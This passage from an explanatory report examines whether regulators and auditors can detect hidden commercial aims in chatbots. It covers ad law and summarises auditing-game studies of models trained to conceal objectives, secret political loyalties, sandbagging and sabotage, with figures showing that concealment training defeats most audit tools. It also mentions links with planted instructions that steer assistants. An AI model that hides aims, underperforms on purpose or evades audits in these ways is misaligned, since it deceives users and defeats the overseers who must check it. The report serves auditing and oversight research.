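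The ChatGPT case also shows how much outsiders depend on what the company tells them. US Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI in January 2026 asking how it would protect users from manipulation by chatbot ads. In the letter, which his office published, he pointed out that OpenAI had announced its advertising test a few weeks after denying that it was testing ads. The denial may well have been true at the time.

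### What the law requires

The main US rule, which long predates chatbots, is the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC treats an ad as deceptive if its format misleads people into thinking it isn't an ad. FTC staff applied this principle to AI in a 2023 blog post, writing that people should know if an AI product is steering them towards a website, service or product because of a commercial relationship. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) also concludes that US rules require platforms to explicitly mark where they insert ads.

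In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits a business from hiding the commercial purpose of a message when this is likely to change a consumer's decision. Some practices are always unfair, including failing to disclose paid promotion in editorial content or paid positions in search results. A court might have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as either, but the general ban does not depend on that decision.

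The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and identify who paid for them. Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large must also publish an archive of the ads they have shown. A similar archive for chatbots would give auditors the advertiser names and campaign dates they need to compare answers. But these duties apply to a chatbot only if it legally counts as one of these services.

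The EU's AI Act requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, but this doesn't tell them whether the system has a sales goal. The Act's ban on manipulative AI covers only techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An assistant that talks someone out of emergency care might fall under the ban, but one that recommends an overpriced hotel probably would not.

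Advertising rules fit a secret payment from a hotel chain better than they fit the airline's voucher. The customer already knew he was talking to the airline's assistant, so he would have learned little from a label disclosing the airline's commercial interest. A regulator might do better to argue that the assistant misled the customer about which option suited him. Companies that plant instructions in links seem to have a weaker defence, because their promotion reaches the user as the assistant's own advice.

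The closest well-known enforcement case involves LendEDU, a comparison website. In 2020, it agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it presented its rankings of student loans and other financial products as objective while selling higher positions to lenders. A chatbot company that promised independent answers and secretly sold places in them would face much the same accusation. The FTC can demand contracts and internal emails during an investigation, so it could prove payment without a detector, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

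## Auditing games: what access to the model adds

Most of the detectors described so far work only from an assistant's words. Researchers run auditing games to find out how much more an investigator could learn from the training data or the model itself. One team trains a secret aim into a model, and other people or AI agents try to discover it. The organisers know the aim, so they can score the investigators' answers.

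### The first game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, a program that developers often use to score a chatbot's answers and so teach it which kind to give. They taught the model 52 supposed quirks of reward models, then trained it to exploit many of them and keep this secret. The model put chocolate in recipes, asked for tips and recommended bottled water too often.

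Someone who read only the transcripts might reasonably suspect a deal with a bottled-water company, but there was none.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it. One team's failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

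The success rates don't apply directly to advertising, because the model's hidden aim was not commercial. That aim was probably harder to guess than most sales goals, since anyone who audits an airline's assistant will think to check whether it promotes vouchers. But an auditor who suspects a sales goal would also have to trace odd recommendations back to their cause.

### What each kind of access contributes

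Auditors can often identify a hidden behaviour through conversation alone when it appears in ordinary answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The behaviours included subtle self-promotion and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent, usually with one extra tool, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

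| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and have the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choose the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, and push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The techniques can work because a model that hides something as an assistant may reveal it in another role. When one model was made to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover that the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

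None of these three techniques needs the model's weights, but an airline's customer can't use them in a chat window. Even the agent limited to chat could write the system prompt, which a customer can't do. However, chat alone reliably exposed self-promotion, the behaviour closest to advertising.

The scoring was generous, since the agent could succeed with nine of its ten guesses wrong. Every model also had a secret, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a secret in a model that had none.

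Training data can reveal why a model behaves as it does. An auditor who notices the bottled water can search the data for it and find the documents about reward models. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game, and searching the data by meaning was important to winning. If a developer had trained an assistant to favour a hotel chain, a similar search might find example conversations that all recommend it.

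Reading the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it writes, also helped. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into text. One copy of the model describes the numbers in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Without seeing the training data, agents found the hidden aim 12–15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for reading internal activity.

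The descriptions can be wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. If descriptions of an assistant's activity kept mentioning the promotion of one brand, an auditor would have a good lead but not proof.

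Access to the weights also lets an auditor train the model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each model report what it has learned. With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench now reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the advantage may be very small.

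They also applied the add-on to a rebuilt version of the model from the first game. Its answers then revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 before, but never the aim behind them. An auditor could learn this way that an assistant pushes a product without learning why.

### Models that favour a person or a brand

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to serve one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged them to act, for example through political violence. Otherwise it behaved normally. They tried five ways of questioning the models, using fixed sets of prompts. When the prompts did not name the politician, none of the five exposed the loyalty. When the prompts did name the politician, the most successful method exposed it in 5 of 30 attempts (17%).

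An auditor of an airline's assistant starts with the equivalent of the politician's name, since the airline is the obvious beneficiary. An auditor of ChatGPT would have more than 100,000 advertisers to consider. But a sales goal should be easier to find than the political loyalty in one respect, because it has to influence many conversations to be worth paying for, while the political loyalty could stay inactive except with rare users.

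Screening the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations from each of several mixtures. In a mixture with 12.5% planted examples, five of the seven conversations with the most worrying rating were planted. With about 3% planted, one of the three conversations with that rating was planted. These counts are small, and incitement to violence is much easier to spot than a favorable mention of a hotel.

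In the experiment closest to hidden advertising, *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) gave a small Llama model a preference for Fanta without using any training text about the drink. It then tested the model with automated auditors that had no information about what to look for. Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic, found the preference in 33% of its sessions, and the AuditBench agent found it in 17%.

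Talaei and colleagues next attached a very small add-on to the original model and trained the add-on to imitate the suspect model's word probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. It was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learned the strongest consistent one, the preference for Fanta. With the add-on, the original model showed the preference much more openly. Petri found it in every session and the AuditBench agent in 67%.

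The improvement was smaller on a Qwen model, where Petri's success rate rose from 8% to 47%. The add-on may also have had an advantage in these tests because it resembles the technique the researchers used to plant the preference. They warn that it may work less well on biases planted in other ways.

The Qwen model named Fanta in 82% of its answers to questions about soft drinks, so an auditor who thought to ask about them might not have needed the add-on.

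*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) looked for favouritism that researchers had not planted, and found that some popular models play down controversies about the companies that made them. Outsiders can run this test just by questioning the models, because they can compare the answers with those from other companies' models. The result doesn't show whether a company intended this behaviour.

### How the training method changes the result

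Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on conversations that demonstrated each behaviour and others on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the weaker method, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. In the harder group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Concealment training can therefore remove most of the benefit of extra access.

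A company that wanted its assistant to sell something would probably train it on example conversations, so the lower figure may be more relevant. But that figure depends on how well the model learned the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their behaviour clearly enough for a fair test. Its detection method, which trains only a limited part of the model, worked on all seven.

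Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 19 test models and found that one tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Such a tool might work better on an undamaged commercial model than on a damaged test model. Other training methods leave obvious traces in the internal activity, which would make a tool seem more effective than it is.

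*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Anthropic has tested three tools that had each helped in earlier auditing games. AI agents using any of these tools predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that read only transcripts.

### Automated auditors and human teams

In the first game, all three human teams with full access found the model's hidden objective. Anthropic's agents, which could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internal activity, succeeded 13% of the time when working alone, and often stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The human teams were probably still better, because if each had a 42% chance, all three would have succeeded only about 7% of the time.

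Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have improved their scores. Later models might do better, but nobody appears to have published a new comparison with human teams.

Human auditors can also do badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team examined five models, two of which were sandbagging (secretly underperforming on tests). The other three were not, but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it was allowed to retrain the models, it got two right, one fewer than if it had labelled none of them as sandbagging.

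Retraining did provide useful evidence. Retraining on a single correct example restored the full ability of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved benign models as well.

A person working with an automated agent did better on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that this pair identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two innocent ones. The problem was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

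### What access could outsiders get?

Outsiders can usually only query a model, and researcher programmes don't necessarily change this. OpenAI's programme, for example, has offered API credits, which pay for more queries but don't give researchers the weights or training data.

Disclosing the system prompt is much easier and would settle the airline case. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps, but an airline that builds an assistant on Claude writes its own prompt. A regulator could demand that prompt from the airline or the platform that hosts its assistant.

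An auditor should check that the disclosed prompt is the real one by running the same model with that prompt and comparing its answers with those customers get. Suppose the airline removed the sales goal before handing over its prompt. At the rates Jiang and colleagues measured in open-source models, about 20 independent replies from each version would usually be enough to detect a direct instruction, and about 160 to detect a concealed one.

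A platform that hosts a model an operator has trained further may have both the original and the altered version. It could then run Talaei and colleagues' comparison or Shenoy and colleagues' add-on without asking the operator for anything. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that simulated customers misusing such a training service to make a model obey harmful requests in code. Their method identified the problem in 57.8% of attempts. It also produces false alarms: when they looked for hidden underperformance, 33.0% of the reports from the two models that had it described something similar, but so did 15.8% of the reports from models without it.

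If the developer trained the aim into the model, outsiders need its cooperation or a legal power to inspect it. The most realistic arrangement seems to be supervised inspection, in which inspectors would choose the tests, run them on the developer's computers, and take away the results but not the weights. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Ordinary researchers have no such right. Inspections would also take a lot of work, since Taylor and colleagues' team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misclassified three. A regulator would have to save them for developers it already had reason to suspect.

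Developers can audit their own models much more easily than outsiders can, but they may not want to find every problem. Anthropic has an interest in catching a model that sabotages Anthropic, but a developer that had secretly sold influence over its model's answers would have little reason to look for that influence. A clean result from such a developer's own audit would mean little unless outsiders had chosen the tests and seen all the results.
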